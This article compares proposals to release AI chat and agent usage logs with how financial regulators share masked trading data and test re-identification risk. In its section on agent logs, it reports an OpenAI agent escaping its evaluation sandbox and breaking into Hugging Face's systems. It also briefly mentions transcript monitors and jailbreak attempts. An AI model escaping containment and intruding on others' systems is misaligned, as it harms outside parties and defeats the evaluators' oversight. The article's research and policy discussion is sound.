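# What financial-market data sharing can teach about releasing AI usage logs

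## What are AI usage logs, and who wants to see them?

An AI usage log is a company's stored record of what people and programs sent to its models, what the models answered or did, and when. Each conversation with a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini leaves a transcript, the full text of what passed between user and model. So does each run of an AI agent, a model that does a job by taking actions such as editing files or opening web pages.

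The companies that run the models hold most of this material. Anthropic (2026), the maker of Claude, describes it as "concentrated in a handful of labs" and argues that more of it should reach researchers, policymakers and the public. Logs are the most direct evidence of how often people use AI for fraud, medical advice or companionship. They also contain diagnoses, trade secrets and quarrels that users never meant to publish.

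Stock exchanges and financial regulators face a similar conflict. They hold records of who offered to buy or sell what, at what price, and who traded with whom. For decades they have shared parts of those records with investors, academics and the public while trying, not always successfully, to hide the traders' names.

### What a log contains

WildChat is a good public example of a consumer chat log. Researchers built it by offering free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) lists its fields: the full text from both sides, the model, the time, the number of turns, the detected language, the results of automatic moderation, the user's country and state, a scrambled version of the internet address, and the request header (technical details that a browser sends). The timestamps are precise enough that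 *Worth the Wait?* (2026) could calculate, to the second, how long users waited for each reply. A company's own log will usually tie all this to an account with an email address and perhaps a payment card. Even without the text, a stranger could learn from such a record that somebody in Tasmania chats in Hungarian at three in the morning.

Business customers usually reach a model through an API, which lets their own software, such as a shop's customer-service bot, send requests and receive answers. Customers often run monitoring software on this traffic, so both they and the AI provider may keep records. According to *AI Trust OS* (2026), products such as LangSmith and Datadog's monitoring service capture the chain of steps behind an answer, the number of tokens (word fragments) used, the response time, test results and, in some set-ups, the inputs and outputs themselves. A business log may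 therefore contain the full text of requests and answers, or only measurements such as token counts and response times.

Agent logs are much longer, and they record actions as well as text. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, an agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions, according to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), a digest of writing on AI and society.

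Intermediaries have logs too. OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to models from many companies, and *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. Model developers have commercial reasons to keep what users type. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues) reviews the privacy policies of six US developers to find out how they use chats to train their models.

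### The market counterparts

Markets keep three comparable records, and one invented example is enough to introduce them. Suppose that on some morning an exchange holds these unfilled offers for shares in a bakery chain:

| Offers to buy | Offers to sell |
|---|---|
| 300 shares at $19.98 | 200 shares at $20.01 |
| 500 shares at $19.97 | 900 shares at $20.03 |

This list is the order book, which contains the unfilled offers to buy and sell a security, arranged by price. An order message is a single instruction that changes the book. At 10:15:02, a trader sends an order message to buy 200 shares at $20.01. The order matches the lowest-priced offer to sell, and the exchange records a sale of 200 shares at $20.01. Transaction data consists of records of completed trades, with the price, size, time and sometimes the parties.

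At 10:15:40 the owner of the 900 shares sends another order message to cancel the offer. Transaction data will never include those 900 shares, although the offer may have influenced everyone who saw it. Similarly, a count of completed AI tasks leaves out the requests a chatbot refused, which may be the ones a misuse researcher cares about most.

### Masks and how they fail

Any of these records becomes sensitive once somebody can link it to a name. The usual first defence is a masked identifier, a code that replaces the name but stays the same across records. If the exchange labels the owner of the 900 shares T-4417, a researcher can follow T-4417 through a year of orders and cancellations without learning who the owner is.

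WildChat does this with a hash, a formula that turns an internet address into a string of characters and always gives the same string for the same address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used these strings to link conversations that may come from one person, but the links are rough. While preparing the data, the researchers removed 3,099 hashed addresses and their roughly 677,000 conversations, an average of more than 200 per address. Traffic that heavy looks more like programs or shared networks than individuals, and the paper treats its user-level results from WildChat with caution.

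Re-identification means working out which real person or firm a masked record belongs to, and it rarely requires decoding the mask. Suppose perhaps forty traders sold shares in the bakery chain on the same three days, but only T-4417 sold 120,000 in total. If a pension fund then mentions in its annual report that it sold 120,000 of the bakery's shares that week, anyone with the trading records can link T-4417 to the fund, along with every other record under that code.

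The annual report in this example is auxiliary data, which is outside information that somebody can match with a released record to identify its owner. The exchange could not have known what the report would contain, because the report came out after the data. But a chat record may itself contain identifying information, because people paste in CVs and name their employers.

### What researchers want

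*Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, named the problem the "use case information gap". Companies let outsiders attack their products to find weaknesses, a practice known as red teaming. Red teamers can find out that a chatbot will write a convincing phishing email, but not how many people ask for one, and a policymaker with limited money needs to know which harms are common. CDT adds that without usage data, nobody can investigate unforeseen harms.

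Misuse researchers want to follow individual users over time, with their identities masked. One request for a polite letter from a bank looks harmless, but forty in a week, each naming a different bank, look suspicious. The researchers also want to see which requests the AI refused and how the user then rephrased them.

Safety researchers study the model's behaviour more than the user's, so they need logs that keep harmful answers and record every step of agent runs. Among other things, they test monitors, which are programs that read transcripts and flag dangerous behaviour. *sharetrawl* (2026), a collection of chats on Hugging Face, exists partly because public datasets often remove harmful output, which makes it hard to test monitors against real use.

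Social researchers want to know who relies on AI, for what, and how that reliance changes. Governments have overlapping interests. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) names risks that nobody can see from inside one company: over-reliance in particular sectors or regions, market concentration, and unequal access. It lists system logs and agent activity logs among the evidence that would help.

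Without logs, researchers look for evidence of AI use elsewhere. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) tracks AI harms through Reddit posts, starting from forums such as r/ChatbotAddiction, r/AIPsychosisRecovery and r/legaladvice. These posts can reveal a new harm early, but they come from people who feel harmed and choose to write about it, and someone who has successfully used a chatbot to commit fraud has no reason to post.

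### What the companies publish

The companies publish figures about their own traffic, mostly as aggregates (counts, shares or summaries published in place of individual records). OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* presented the largest study of consumer ChatGPT use up to September 2025, and OpenAI also runs Signals, a regularly updated set of aggregates. Anthropic publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports on Claude's role in work. No outsider can match the scale of these studies. However, *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?*, from the non-profit laboratory Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), points out that the companies share their analyses without the underlying data. Outsiders therefore cannot analyse the data to answer their own questions, apart from three research groups that Anthropic admitted to a pilot in spring 2026.

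So what everyone else learns depends on which questions the company chooses to ask. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared the providers' reports and found no estimate of political content in them. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* shows that such an estimate is possible. It draws on 73,852 people in the United States who agreed to share a year of ChatGPT conversations, and it estimates that 7.8% of those conversations involved politics, government or law.

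Categories have a similar effect. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, notes that OpenAI's category for seeking information covers everything from interpreting symptoms to celebrity trivia. Uses particular to one country showed up only when the researchers grouped the conversations without OpenAI's list. The Rutgers project shows how much a definition can change a result from the same data. About 10% of its conversations are mainly about health, but the share reaches 22% when a classifier checks every conversation for health and counts emotional support.

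Some reports also leave out whole classes of customer. When Anthropic introduced Clio in 2024, the results it published excluded business accounts. Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, is a tool in which Claude reads conversations and people see only grouped summaries. The public mostly gets totals on misuse. Anthropic counted 398,000 appeals from banned users in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans. It also sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child-exploitation reports. A fraud researcher can do little with these totals because they don't show what most of the banned users were doing or how.

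### What the public collections hold

Anyone can read the conversations in public chat datasets and analyze them however they like, but the users who appear in these datasets are not representative.

WildChat is the best-known public collection of AI usage logs. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), its users consented twice, the second time to the publication of their data. The chatbots were hosted on Hugging Face, so the users were probably more technical and more "online" than average. Anthropic finds that the collection leans towards casual and creative use compared with Claude's traffic. The largest public release covers April 2023 to July 2025 and excludes conversations that the moderation filters flagged as toxic, so it lacks much of what a misuse researcher would look for first.

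Individual users are also hard to follow in WildChat. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) counts more than 2.6 million users, nearly 95% of whom have a single conversation. Late in the period, the number of daily conversations jumps in ways that do not look like people chatting, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* discarded everything from September 2024 onwards. That paper also used logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a commercial service, which the researchers are not allowed to release. Other scholars can therefore check its findings on WildChat but not those on Copilot.

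LMSYS-Chat-1M, another widely used set, comes from sessions in which visitors tried out and compared models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found many adversarial and explicit prompts in it. Duplicates made up 37.4% of the flagged messages and 66% of the attempts to get round a model's safeguards. A researcher who treated the set as ordinary use would badly overestimate how often people attack chatbots.

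Other collections gather chats that users made public themselves. ShareGPT holds ChatGPT conversations that people chose to upload through a browser extension. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations from public share links on five platforms, and *sharetrawl* has extended that work to 244,484 conversations on nine platforms, with toxic output left in. These sets come closer to what safety researchers need, but users' consent is less clear. A person who creates a link for a colleague may not expect the whole internet to read it. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reported that a researcher had found the chats on the Internet Archive, and that some users may not have understood what sharing meant.

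### The AI Observatory

In 2026 Anka Reuel of Stanford, Shayne Longpre of MIT and their colleagues pooled seven such datasets, including WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, into the AI Observatory. *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo's article for MIT Technology Review, quotes Reuel's complaint that "there is no independent source to corroborate" company reports. The Observatory covers 24,521 conversations, or 85,633 pairs of prompt and answer, between about 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025. The team labelled the material with 145 features, such as topic, purpose, style of interaction and sensitive content, and released the labels without redistributing the chats.

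The result that drew attention concerns Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses a filter to select conversations relevant to work. The Observatory team reproduced the filter and ran it over their own collection. As MINT Research summarises the findings, it would have excluded 48% of the conversations, and the excluded ones differed in kind:

| Subject | Share of the excluded conversations | Share in Anthropic's analysis |
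|---|---|---|
| Health and relationships | 44.2% | 31.2% |
| Harassment and hate | 27.5% | 5.66% |
| Sexual content | 16.7% | 2.4% |

Anyone who mistook the filtered data for the full record would greatly underestimate how involved chatbots are in people's private lives and in abuse.

The 48%, however, describes the Observatory's collection and not Claude's traffic, where the share would probably be lower. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* cites an Anthropic report in which computer and mathematical tasks alone made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026. The figure also doesn't show that Anthropic hid anything. The Economic Index is meant to answer economic questions, and its January 2026 edition, which covers a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records, does separate personal and educational use from work. Anthropic told Guo that its reports follow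 the specific questions of its research teams, which is roughly what the critics say.

The Observatory's own sample is open to two opposing biases. People who donate conversations may hold back the embarrassing ones, which would make sensitive use look rarer than it is. Visitors who come to a test site to provoke a model would make it look more common. The team cannot tell which error is larger without a company's log for comparison.

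### Why finance is a useful comparison

A fund that wants to sell a large holding has an honest reason for secrecy, because other traders who learned of the plan would sell first and the fund would get a worse price. A trader who posts offers only to mislead others, and cancels them before anyone can accept, also wants secrecy. Order messages identify both by the same kind of code, and a regulator cannot look for the misleading trader without also holding the fund's records. An AI company's logs similarly mix patients asking about HIV tests with swindlers asking for fake bank letters.

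Chat datasets are beginning to come with the kind of terms that finance uses. *EduWild* (2026), a set of conversations with teacher-configured chatbots, is due to be shared under an agreement that forbids re-identification and commercial use. LMSYS-Chat-1M forbids redistribution, so a study of mistreatment in it could publish its code, totals and non-text features, but no messages. These are small collections from volunteers, and few people would gain much by breaking the rules. Financial regulators and exchanges have had to write terms for records where identifying a competitor can be worth a great deal of money.

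## Who is allowed to see which market data?

Financial regulators and exchanges usually share a record in several versions rather than publishing it whole or withholding it completely. Each version has an access tier, which defines who may see which data, in what detail and on what terms. Two hypothetical cases, a bond trade and a stock order, show how the tiers differ.

At 10:20 on Tuesday, March 3, 2026, a pension fund sells $18 million of the bakery chain's bonds to a dealer at 97.25 cents on the dollar. Dealers buy bonds from some customers and resell them to others, so this one now has these bonds to sell. A rival who knew the amount could guess that the dealer was keen to sell and bid low.

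The stock order is the cancelled offer to sell 900 of the chain's shares.

### The live feeds

US dealers report bond trades through TRACE, a system run by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. They have 15 minutes to report each trade, so a trade made at 10:20 must be reported by 10:35. FINRA had planned to shorten that limit but proposed in June 2025 to keep it, according to the SEC (2025), the US securities regulator.

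FINRA publishes the trade as soon as the report arrives, with the bond's identifying code, the price and the time, but not the names of the dealer or the fund. The public sees "5MM+" instead of the exact size. According to FINRA's *TRACE Reporting Timeframes*, the cap on displayed sizes is $5 million for investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe, and $1 million for riskier ones. FINRA includes the true sizes only in daily totals.

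The cap protects the dealer because rivals learn that somebody sold a large block at 97.25, but not whether the dealer is holding $6 million or $60 million. The published price is exact because other investors need it to judge their own dealers' quotes. Caps are higher in busier markets. For two-year US Treasury notes the cap is $250 million, and FINRA releases the individual trades only at the end of the day.

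Anyone may use the feed for free for personal, non-commercial purposes. Under the fee schedule in FINRA's *7730. Trade Reporting and Compliance Engine (TRACE)*, as of May 2025, a professional pays $60 a month per display for corporate bond data. A company that wants the continuous feed for its own systems pays $1,500 a month, or $400 if it is tax-exempt.

The stock order is disclosed differently, because exchanges publish offers as well as trades. The basic feed shows the best price on each side of the order book, so the 900 shares appear on it at 10:15:02, when another trader buys the 200 cheaper ones, and disappear 38 seconds later. Free websites usually show prices about 15 minutes late. Professional traders pay for a fuller feed that also lists the orders behind the best price, so they could see the 900 shares as soon as the order arrived.

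### Order histories

Exchanges also sell historical data. Nasdaq, for example, sells archives of the messages that added, changed, filled or cancelled each visible order, timestamped to the nanosecond. The price usually depends on who is buying and whether they want to pass the data on. A researcher with the archive can rebuild the bakery chain's order book at any instant and see when the owner of the 900 shares withdrew them.

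The archive numbers each order separately but does not normally name its owner. If a trader bought 5,000 shares through one order and cancelled another a second later, the two orders would look unrelated. This protects the trader's strategy but also makes misleading offers hard to prove, because the evidence usually lies in what one party did on both sides of the book.

### Exact bond trades, six months late

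For bonds, FINRA sells a file called Historic TRACE Data. It gives the true $18 million and includes both dealers' reports when one dealer sells to another, whereas the live feed carries only the seller's. It contains no dealer identifiers, not even masked ones. The March trade could not appear in it before September 2026. FINRA holds back trades in bonds built from pools of loans, such as mortgages, for at least 18 months.

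Buyers pay $2,000 to set up access and $2,000 a year for corporate bond data. Tax-exempt organisations pay $1,000 for setup and $500 a year. Buyers also sign an agreement, and most must pay extra to redistribute the data in bulk. Individuals who want the data for personal use pay only for the storage medium and delivery.

The delay protects current positions. By September the dealer has probably resold the bonds, so the exact size no longer helps anyone bid against it. Leaving out identifiers protects the dealer's habits, which may last much longer than any one position. Without identifiers, a rival cannot easily collect one dealer's trades over several years and work out how it usually behaves after a large purchase.

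### How 18 months became six

When FINRA introduced the historic file in 2010, it released the data with an 18-month delay. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-24* called this delay "a conservative measure", meant to keep people from using the data to identify current trading, positions or strategies. But few dealers bought the file, and firms told FINRA that the data was too old to be useful. FINRA (2017), a filing with the SEC, proposed cutting the delay to six months for corporate and government agency bonds. FINRA said in the filing that it knew of no complaints about leaks.

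The lack of complaints is weak evidence. Most subscribers were data vendors and research firms, so the people with the most to gain from spotting a rival's position were hardly looking at the data.

FINRA's test of the risk is better evidence. For bonds issued between 2012 and 2014, it tracked the positions of 1,509 market participants until February 2016 and measured how long they took to close each one. If most positions close within six months, publishing them after six months reveals little about what participants still hold. Of nearly three million daily positions in corporate bonds, holders closed 74.5% on the same day and another 21.9% within 180 days. The remaining 3.6% lasted longer, and most of those were still open when the sample ended.

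FINRA then looked for the bonds where outsiders could most easily work out who held what. It found 642 corporate bonds in which every position lasted more than 180 days. These issues averaged $38 million, compared with $315 million for the others. A typical position was about a third of the issue, and on average 1.3 participants traded each bond, compared with 42 for the others, so a trade can point to the holder even without a name.

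There were only 862 positions in these bonds, and holders closed about 15% of them between six and 18 months after buying. With a six-month delay, those roughly 130 purchases would have become public while the holders still owned the bonds. An 18-month delay would have prevented this. FINRA concluded that the risk was limited to small issues that few people trade, and that the information would be of little use to anyone. It admitted that some firms might avoid such bonds as a result, making them harder to sell.

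The filing puts these positions at less than 0.02% of the sample, but its own counts give about 0.03%. For agency bonds, which FINRA tested in the same way, 816 of 425,823 positions is 0.19%, which is still small but roughly ten times the stated figure. More importantly, the test measured how long positions last, not whether old trades reveal a strategy, which was one of the original worries. To address that worry, FINRA relied on keeping dealer identifiers out of the file.

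Three of the four groups that commented on the 2015 proposal supported shortening the delay. One of the three, the securities industry's trade association, worried about bonds backed by pools of loans, some of which FINRA did not yet publish data on. FINRA kept the 18-month delay for these bonds. The fourth group objected that nothing sent online is private. FINRA replied that the file describes securities, not customers, and that the public had already seen most of the data.

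The SEC accepted the analysis in its *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change To Reduce the Delay Period* (2017). It also noted FINRA's comparison with municipal bonds, whose regulator reveals the exact size of trades above $5 million after only five business days. The six-month delay took effect on October 2, 2017, according to findknowdo's *FINRA Highlights Change to Delay Periods for Historic TRACE Data Sets*.

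### Universities and controlled rooms

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-43* describes another version of the data, which universities can buy. It replaces each dealer's identity with a masked identifier, arrives at least 36 months late, and comes under a contract that bans re-identification, because masking can fail. The contract can't stop a determined reader from trying to identify a dealer, but the university can face consequences for the attempt.

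Some data owners prefer to keep their files in-house. They use a secure research environment, a controlled computer system where approved people can analyse the data but not take it away. The Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, runs one at its Research Data and Service Centre in Frankfurt. The centre's records include the securities that German banks hold, so the bakery chain's bonds would appear there if a German bank bought some, but the American trade would not.

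Researchers apply to the centre with a description of their project. Once approved, they work on its computers and receive their tables only after staff have checked that nobody could identify an individual bank in them. Working in the centre's room protects against copying, whereas a contract only allows copying to be punished afterwards. The staff check protects against results that accidentally reveal too much. These rules are inconvenient because a researcher may have to travel, and another who doubts the findings cannot simply download the data and test them.

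### The regulator's own copy

FINRA has the dealer's identity and the exact amount, $18 million, as soon as the TRACE report arrives, but the report identifies the seller only as a customer. FINRA's staff would have to ask the dealer for its records to learn that the seller was the pension fund. For the stock order, regulators can consult the Consolidated Audit Trail, which links the orders that one customer places through different brokers.

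The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and most swaps, has similarly detailed records. Exchanges and brokers send it confidential daily reports on trades and large positions, and its swap records name the parties. Its economists sometimes write papers with outside academics who work on this data under confidentiality rules. CFTC's *Collaboration with Researchers* lists twelve current partners.

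Regulators can also stop collecting data. On July 17, 2026, the CFTC ended routine reports of large positions in swaps on physical commodities, according to Gibson Dunn's *Derivatives, Legislative and Regulatory Weekly Update* (2026). Neither CFTC staff nor academics will have that daily series for later dates.

### Weekly totals

Most people see only totals from the CFTC's position records. Suppose the bakery chain protects itself against rising flour prices with wheat futures, which are contracts to buy wheat later at a price fixed now. If its position is large enough, its broker reports it to the CFTC every day. In the public Commitments of Traders report each week, the CFTC adds that position to those of other producers, merchants and users of wheat to protect each trader's identity.

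The CFTC's *Commitments of Traders (COT) Reports Descriptions* explains the report's safeguards. The free report normally comes out on Friday at 3:30 p.m. and shows positions from the Tuesday before. It covers only markets with at least 20 traders above the reporting level. This is a minimum group size, a rule that suppresses any aggregate covering fewer than a set number of people or records.

When a category in a market has fewer than four traders, the CFTC hides the number of traders but still publishes the size of their positions. One reader asked how money managers could hold 5,762 contracts to buy ethane when the report listed no such traders. If the CFTC published a count of two, each trader could subtract its own position from the total and learn the other's. With the count hidden, neither can be sure that the rest belongs to one trader.

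The CFTC's monthly report on banks' positions follows a similar rule. According to the CFTC's *Explanatory Notes*, the report covers markets where at least five banks have reportable positions. If a market has fewer than four American banks or fewer than four foreign banks, the report gives only the total number of banks.

FINRA applies a lower minimum to collateralized mortgage obligations, which are bonds backed by home loans. Under *6750. Dissemination of Transaction Information*, trades of $1 million or more in these bonds appear only in weekly and monthly aggregates, and a bond is included only if it had at least five such trades, reported by at least two firms. This hides individual trades from the public, but when only two dealers reported, it gives them less protection from each other because either can subtract its own trades from the aggregate.

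### Large swaps

A swap is a contract between two parties to exchange payments, for example a fixed rate of interest for one that moves with the market. They calculate the payments from a notional amount, which in an ordinary interest rate swap never changes hands. A bank that agrees to a very large swap usually makes other trades to offset the risk. Anyone who learned of the swap before the bank finished those trades could trade ahead of it and make them more expensive.

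US rules therefore require prompt, free publication of most swaps but allow a delay for the largest. They bar public data from naming the parties or helping anyone identify them. The current delays are in eCFR's *Time delays for public dissemination of swap transaction and pricing data*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations:

| Large swap | Delay |
|---|---|
| Agreed on a regulated trading platform | 15 minutes |
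| Agreed privately, must go through a clearing house, dealer involved | 15 minutes |
| Agreed privately, must go through a clearing house, no dealer involved | 1 hour |
| No clearing requirement, dealer involved, on interest rates, credit, currencies or shares | 30 minutes |
| No clearing requirement, dealer involved, on commodities | 2 hours |
| No clearing requirement, no dealer involved | 24 business hours |

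A clearing house stands between the two parties and pays if one defaults. Weekends and holidays do not count towards the 24 business hours, so a swap agreed at noon on a Friday can stay hidden until noon on Monday. The longer waits mostly apply to less standard deals, whose risk is likely to take longer to offset.

The rules also keep the public from seeing the exact size of many trades. The CFTC's *Post-Initial Appropriate Minimum Block Sizes and Post-Initial Cap Sizes* (2024) lists two thresholds for each kind of swap, one for delayed publication and one for the largest amount shown. For a seven-year dollar interest rate swap, publication can be delayed from $300 million, and amounts above $470 million are shown as $470 million. A $347 million swap may therefore be published late and rounded to $350 million, while a $900 million swap may be published late and shown as $470 million.

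The CFTC must recalculate these thresholds at least once a year. The 2024 thresholds, scheduled to take effect that October, are based on trades from 2023 (CFTC 2024). The CFTC sets the threshold for delay so that swaps below it make up about two-thirds of trading by value, after excluding a few extremely large ones. Mondaq's *Redefining Limits* reports that the threshold for interest rate swaps lasting less than 46 days rose from $8.8 billion in 2023 to $12 billion in 2024, so a $10 billion swap would have exceeded the old threshold but not the new one.

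The details of some commodity swaps could reveal who traded even if the names and amount were hidden. If a contract is for gas delivered at one remote pipeline junction, local traders may know the only company that buys there. The regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, therefore replace the exact delivery point of many privately negotiated commodity swaps with a broader area.

### The tiers side by side

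| Tier | Detail | Delay | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live bond feed | Price and time; size up to a cap; no names | Up to 15 minutes for corporate bonds | Anyone; professionals pay |
| Live stock order feed | Visible orders, normally without owners | Almost none | Paying subscribers |
| Exchange order archive | Every message about visible orders, normally without owners | Varies by exchange | Buyers who accept a licence |
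| Public swap feed | Price; rounded and capped amount; no names | For large swaps, 15 minutes to 24 business hours | Anyone, free |
| Weekly futures positions | Totals by type of trader, in markets with 20 or more large traders | Usually three days | Anyone, free |
| Historic bond file | Exact sizes; no dealer identifiers | At least 6 months, or 18 for bonds built from loan pools | Anyone who signs and pays |
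| Academic bond file | Exact sizes; masked dealer identifiers | At least 36 months | Universities under contract |
| Secure research environment | Detailed confidential records; staff check results | Varies by dataset | Approved researchers |
| Regulator's record | Exact amounts; names or codes for the parties | From minutes to a day or so | Regulator's staff and a few approved academics |

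## How were masked bond trades judged safe to share?

The academic bond file is the closest tier of financial data to what misuse researchers want from AI companies, because its users can follow one party for years without learning its name. FINRA proposed the file in July 2015, the SEC approved it in September 2016, and universities could buy it from February 27, 2017. Between the proposal and the release, FINRA tried to undo its own masking, and dealers still argued that the masking would fail.

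### What the existing file could not answer

Suppose the dealer that bought $18 million of the bakery chain's bonds on March 3 sells $10 million of them to an insurer two days later at 97.60 and keeps the rest for a month. The historic file will eventually contain both trades, and a researcher can compare such prices to estimate what dealers charge their customers. But other dealers may trade the same bond that week, and nothing in the file connects this purchase with this sale, so nobody could tell that one dealer had tied up its own money in $8 million of bonds for a month.

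If the file gave the dealer a code, say D-52, the researcher could add up D-52's purchases, subtract its sales and find the $8 million. Codes also help with simpler questions. For example, a study of whether small customers pay more has to account for dealers that may charge everyone more.

Venkataraman (2016), a finance professor at Southern Methodist University, described his own research to the SEC. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people in the industry complained that new banking rules had made banks' bond dealers less willing to hold bonds for customers. Trading costs, which researchers can measure without dealer codes, had fallen over time, so the market looked healthy. His team also had masked dealer codes for 2003 to 2014, and found that dealers were committing less money to holding bonds than before the crisis, particularly around stressful days. Dealers affiliated with banks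 accounted for most of the decline. Masked codes alone don't show which dealers belong to banks, so the team must have had that information as well.

Venkataraman was not neutral, because he was a visiting scholar at FINRA when he wrote, and FINRA had given his team the masked data directly for a project about which it had approached a few academic groups. The new file would let any university buy similar data.

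### FINRA's attempt to break the masks

When a company issues a bond, an underwriter usually buys the issue and sells it to the first investors. The underwriter's name is public, and the firm may well keep trading the bond afterwards. A reader could therefore guess that the code with the most sales in a bond's first weeks belongs to the underwriter. FINRA has the real names, so it could check how often this guess is right.

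In its June 2016 filing with the SEC, FINRA reported on 15,533,134 trades in 21,164 corporate bonds. The trades ran from February 2012 to February 2016, and the bonds were issued in the first three of those years. For each bond, FINRA found the dealer that had made the most sales, by number rather than dollar value, on the day of issue and over longer periods of up to 30 days. It also looked separately at bonds that only one dealer had traded, where guessing the dealer's identity ought to be easier.

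| Guess | Period | Bonds traded | Guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest seller is the underwriter | Day of issue | 11,825 | about 6% |
| The largest seller is the underwriter | First 30 days | 15,595 | 11% |
| The only dealer is the underwriter | Day of issue | 1,835 | about 12% |
| The only dealer is the underwriter | First 30 days | 2,138 | 17% |

FINRA concluded that the underwriter's name was not enough to identify a masked dealer if the reader had only the file. That is fair for any single bond, because even in the easiest case, guesses based on the name were wrong about five times in six, and the reader could not tell which ones were right.

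The rates are probably low in part because FINRA left out two kinds of trades in which an underwriter would stand out. These are sales to investors at the published offering price on a bond's first day, and the underwriter's transfers to other firms that help sell the issue. SIFMA (2015), the securities industry's trade association, had warned that anyone could use public information to identify dealers from such trades.

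### What the test missed

FINRA measured success one bond at a time, but a dealer's code stays the same across bonds, so a reader can combine weak guesses. If a bank underwrote 200 of the bonds, its code would be the largest seller in 22 of them at FINRA's 11% rate. If 60 other dealers split the remaining 178 evenly, each would lead in about three, and the bank's code would be easy to pick out. In real trading, a very active dealer may lead in many banks' bonds, but the reader could correct for that by checking how often the same code leads in bonds that other banks underwrote. FINRA did not report such a test, so its figures do not show how many dealers a reader could identify by combining bonds.

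The test also used only one piece of auxiliary data. In a footnote to the filing, FINRA named another source, a set of insurance companies' bond trades that academics can buy from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. It lists the bond, the date, the amount, the price, the insurer and the dealer by name.

In the bakery example, the insurer's record would show that it bought $10 million of the bonds at 97.60 on March 5 from a named dealer. The academic file would show D-52 selling the same amount of the same bond on the same day at the same price. There would probably be only one such trade, so a single match would reveal the dealer behind all of D-52's trades, including those with customers who are not insurers. Dealers that never sell to insurers would be safe from this method. FINRA said the insurers' dataset "may contribute" to re-identification, but it reported no attempt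 to match it with the academic file.

SIFMA warned that someone who knows the industry might recognise a masked firm by its trading habits, even without an outside dataset of trades. Some firms always trade in a distinctive way, for example by passing a bond through back-to-back trades before selling it to a customer.

### The safeguards

FINRA accepted that someone could re-identify dealers and relied on several other protections. Some make it harder to identify a dealer, while others limit the damage if someone does or make it easier to find the person responsible.

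FINRA (2015) first proposed to hold trades back for 24 months and asked whether 12 would be enough. After dealers objected, it chose 36. A university therefore could not receive the record of the bakery bond sale before March 2029. The delay makes a dealer's name less valuable to a rival but no harder to find, because the insurer's record will still exist in 2029. FINRA published no calculation to show why three years was enough.

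FINRA limited the data to corporate bonds. Its 2015 proposal also covered government agency bonds and bonds built from pools of loans. FINRA dropped these because fewer dealers might trade them, which would make each dealer easier to identify, and because most academic requests were for corporate bonds.

Each subscriber gets a different code for the same dealer, so one university may know a dealer as D-52 and another as K-9. FINRA said this would help it trace leaks. If a list of D-52's trades turned up at a hedge fund, FINRA could check whose copy used that code. It also hoped that different codes would make it harder for subscribers to work together to unmask dealers.

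The second benefit is doubtful because both universities hold the same trades, with the same bonds, prices and sizes. Two researchers willing to break their contracts could match the trades and translate one set of codes into the other. The first benefit is more solid, though a careful leaker could replace the codes before passing on the data.

Only universities can get the file. According to FINRA's launch notice, it has a code for each side of a trade when both are FINRA members. A dealer with the file could find its own past trades, match the codes to the counterparties it knows, and then track those rivals' trades with others. Professors don't have such records and have less to gain from learning the names.

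The contract bars a subscribing university from trying to identify any market participant and from passing on the data. The university must describe each study to FINRA and name everyone who will see the data. Anything it publishes must be aggregated enough that readers cannot identify a dealer or a trade. If the agreement ends, the university must return or destroy the data.

Under the draft contract that FINRA attached to the 2015 proposal, FINRA could review a university's activities, and the university would pay its own costs. The university would be responsible for the conduct of anyone who got the data through it. Revealing a dealer's identity, even by accident, would end the agreement immediately. These terms give a university good reason to supervise its staff, because one careless paper could end the whole institution's access.

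### What the dealers objected to

Two trade groups spoke for the dealers. SIFMA supported the file but wanted more protection. Bond Dealers of America (BDA), which represents mid-sized firms, opposed it.

Their main request was to replace individual codes with groups of similar dealers. BDA wanted to group them by size, while SIFMA preferred the peer groups that FINRA already used in its report cards for dealers. Either would have protected dealers far better, because a match with an insurer's record would reveal only the named dealer's group, but it would also have prevented anyone from following D-52's $8 million.

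Venkataraman argued that researchers need to group dealers themselves, in ways that suit each question. One study may compare dealers that specialise in risky bonds with those that prefer safe ones, while another may compare dealers that trade more in turbulent weeks with those that withdraw. The second comparison is impossible if someone has already merged the dealers by size. FINRA agreed and kept a separate code for each dealer.

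BDA also wanted the codes to change with each data request. Its members feared that a dealer would become easier to recognise the longer its trades stayed under one code. FINRA refused, because subscribers could then not follow a dealer from one batch to the next. In its summary of the revised proposal, BDA credited itself with winning different codes "for each data set", but FINRA's filing provides only for different codes for each subscriber.

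SIFMA asked for a delay of 48 months rather than 36, but its own letters weaken the case for any particular delay. SIFMA (2016) noted that unmasking a dealer could expose specific clients' trades, and that time does not necessarily make such information harmless.

Both groups had doubts about the contract. BDA pointed out that a subscriber's promise not to identify dealers doesn't bind the people who read the subscriber's papers. FINRA answered that the aggregation rule would protect dealers from those readers. SIFMA asked for proper oversight of the agreements, and FINRA said its existing procedures would apply.

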